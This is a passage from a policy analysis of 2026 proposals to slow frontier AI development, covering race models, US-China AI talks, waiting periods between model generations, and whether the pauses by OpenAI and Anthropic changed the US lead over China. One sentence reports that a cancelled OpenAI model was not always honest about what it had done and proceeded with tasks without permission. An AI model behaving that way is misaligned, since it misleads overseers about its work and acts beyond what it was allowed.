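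The model also implies that the danger grows when teams know more about each other's capabilities, so proposals for labs to publish their progress could make it worse. But the model leaves out ways for rivals to check each other's safety work, which might reduce the danger.

In a more recent race model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, the leader can pause while the follower sprints to catch up. According to The New Indian Express, Amodei's plan assumes this case and relies on chip controls to prevent it. In the model, though, the follower stops sprinting when it comes to expect more harm from a catastrophe, and cutting its chip supply doesn't have the same effect. If the model is right, shared evidence about accidents might do more to bring about a slowdown than further chip controls. Both models treat each side as a single player, although American companies also race one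 another.

### Washington and Beijing on the pace of AI

Trump rejected the slowdown within three days of Amodei's September essay. According to The New Indian Express, he called the fear of AI a "hoax", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's terms, that puts *e* close to 1. China's response was also hostile. The state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

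During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September, the two governments nevertheless agreed to hold talks about AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the talks would take place by November. The White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", for the talks, while China's State Council calls them an AI dialogue (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The governments also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

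In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to share. Chris McGuire thinks the September results may be close to the most that current relations allow. He says China is near enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. Anthropic likewise expects safety talks to go best when the American lead is large.

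In November, Bessent said the dialogue had been set up, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), an article from the Russian state media outlet Sputnik. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing models before release. Unlike a limit on the pace of development, neither testing methods nor an incident channel would weaken either country's position in AI, which may be why the two governments could agree on them.

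In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, dated 30 November, Amodei (2026) discusses what American law could do without China. He wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, with exceptions for safety work. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he would combine such rules with chip controls and limits on China's remote use of data centres.

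The waiting period would delay progress by far less than 60 to 90 days, because researchers could still use the previous model. If each new model makes research 20 per cent faster than the last, going without it for 90 days delays progress by 15 days (90 − 90/1.2). If each new model doubles the pace, the delay is 45 days. The rule would therefore cause little delay while AI progress is steady and much more in a runaway acceleration, which it is meant to prevent.

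OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day. The company wants to limit how far superintelligence may surpass people, and to require developers to prove their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each new capability threshold. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and will publish its own results. Shared standards would keep cautious American companies from falling behind careless ones, but Chinese companies could ignore them unless Beijing adopted them too.

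### Whether the pauses of 2026 changed the gap

OpenAI slowed down several times in 2026. In August it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it said put it at a real competitive disadvantage. It then cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying that the model was not always honest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

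None of this is visible in comparisons with China. Epoch AI's late-November estimate of the gap, six to seven months, is about the same as its earlier average.

The effect of such short pauses would be hard to detect. At 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, two weeks of progress is about half a point, while the uncertainty range for Kimi K3's score was more than four points wide. The usual measure, the backward-looking lag, also doesn't change when the leader stops. A pause shortens the forward-looking lag, but estimates of that lag are much rarer and less certain.

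Another American company can also keep the national lead while OpenAI pauses. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Mowshowitz argued that OpenAI's cancellation allowed Anthropic to hold back its strongest models until the end of the year, unless a competitor caught up. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

Anthropic has since announced its own delay, moving the start of pre-training for its next model back at least six weeks, from November to January 2027, to improve its security and alignment work. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company has moved dozens of technical staff to this work and is moving more than 100 others. Anthropic is also testing a 14-day version of the waiting period. Smaller research projects are continuing and will make up for part of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic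 Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

A six-week delay is about a fifth of a seven-month lead, or 1.6 index points. Any effect will appear only when the delayed model comes out, well into 2027. Outsiders can't check either the original release date or the new one, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out. The blog accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

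Anthropic's longest known delay was for Mythos, which it held back from general release from February to June. In October, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting, according to Tech Trenches. A company can lose its lead to American competitors without changing the country's lead. The delay also kept Chinese developers from learning from Mythos during those months, so it may have hurt Anthropic more than the United States.
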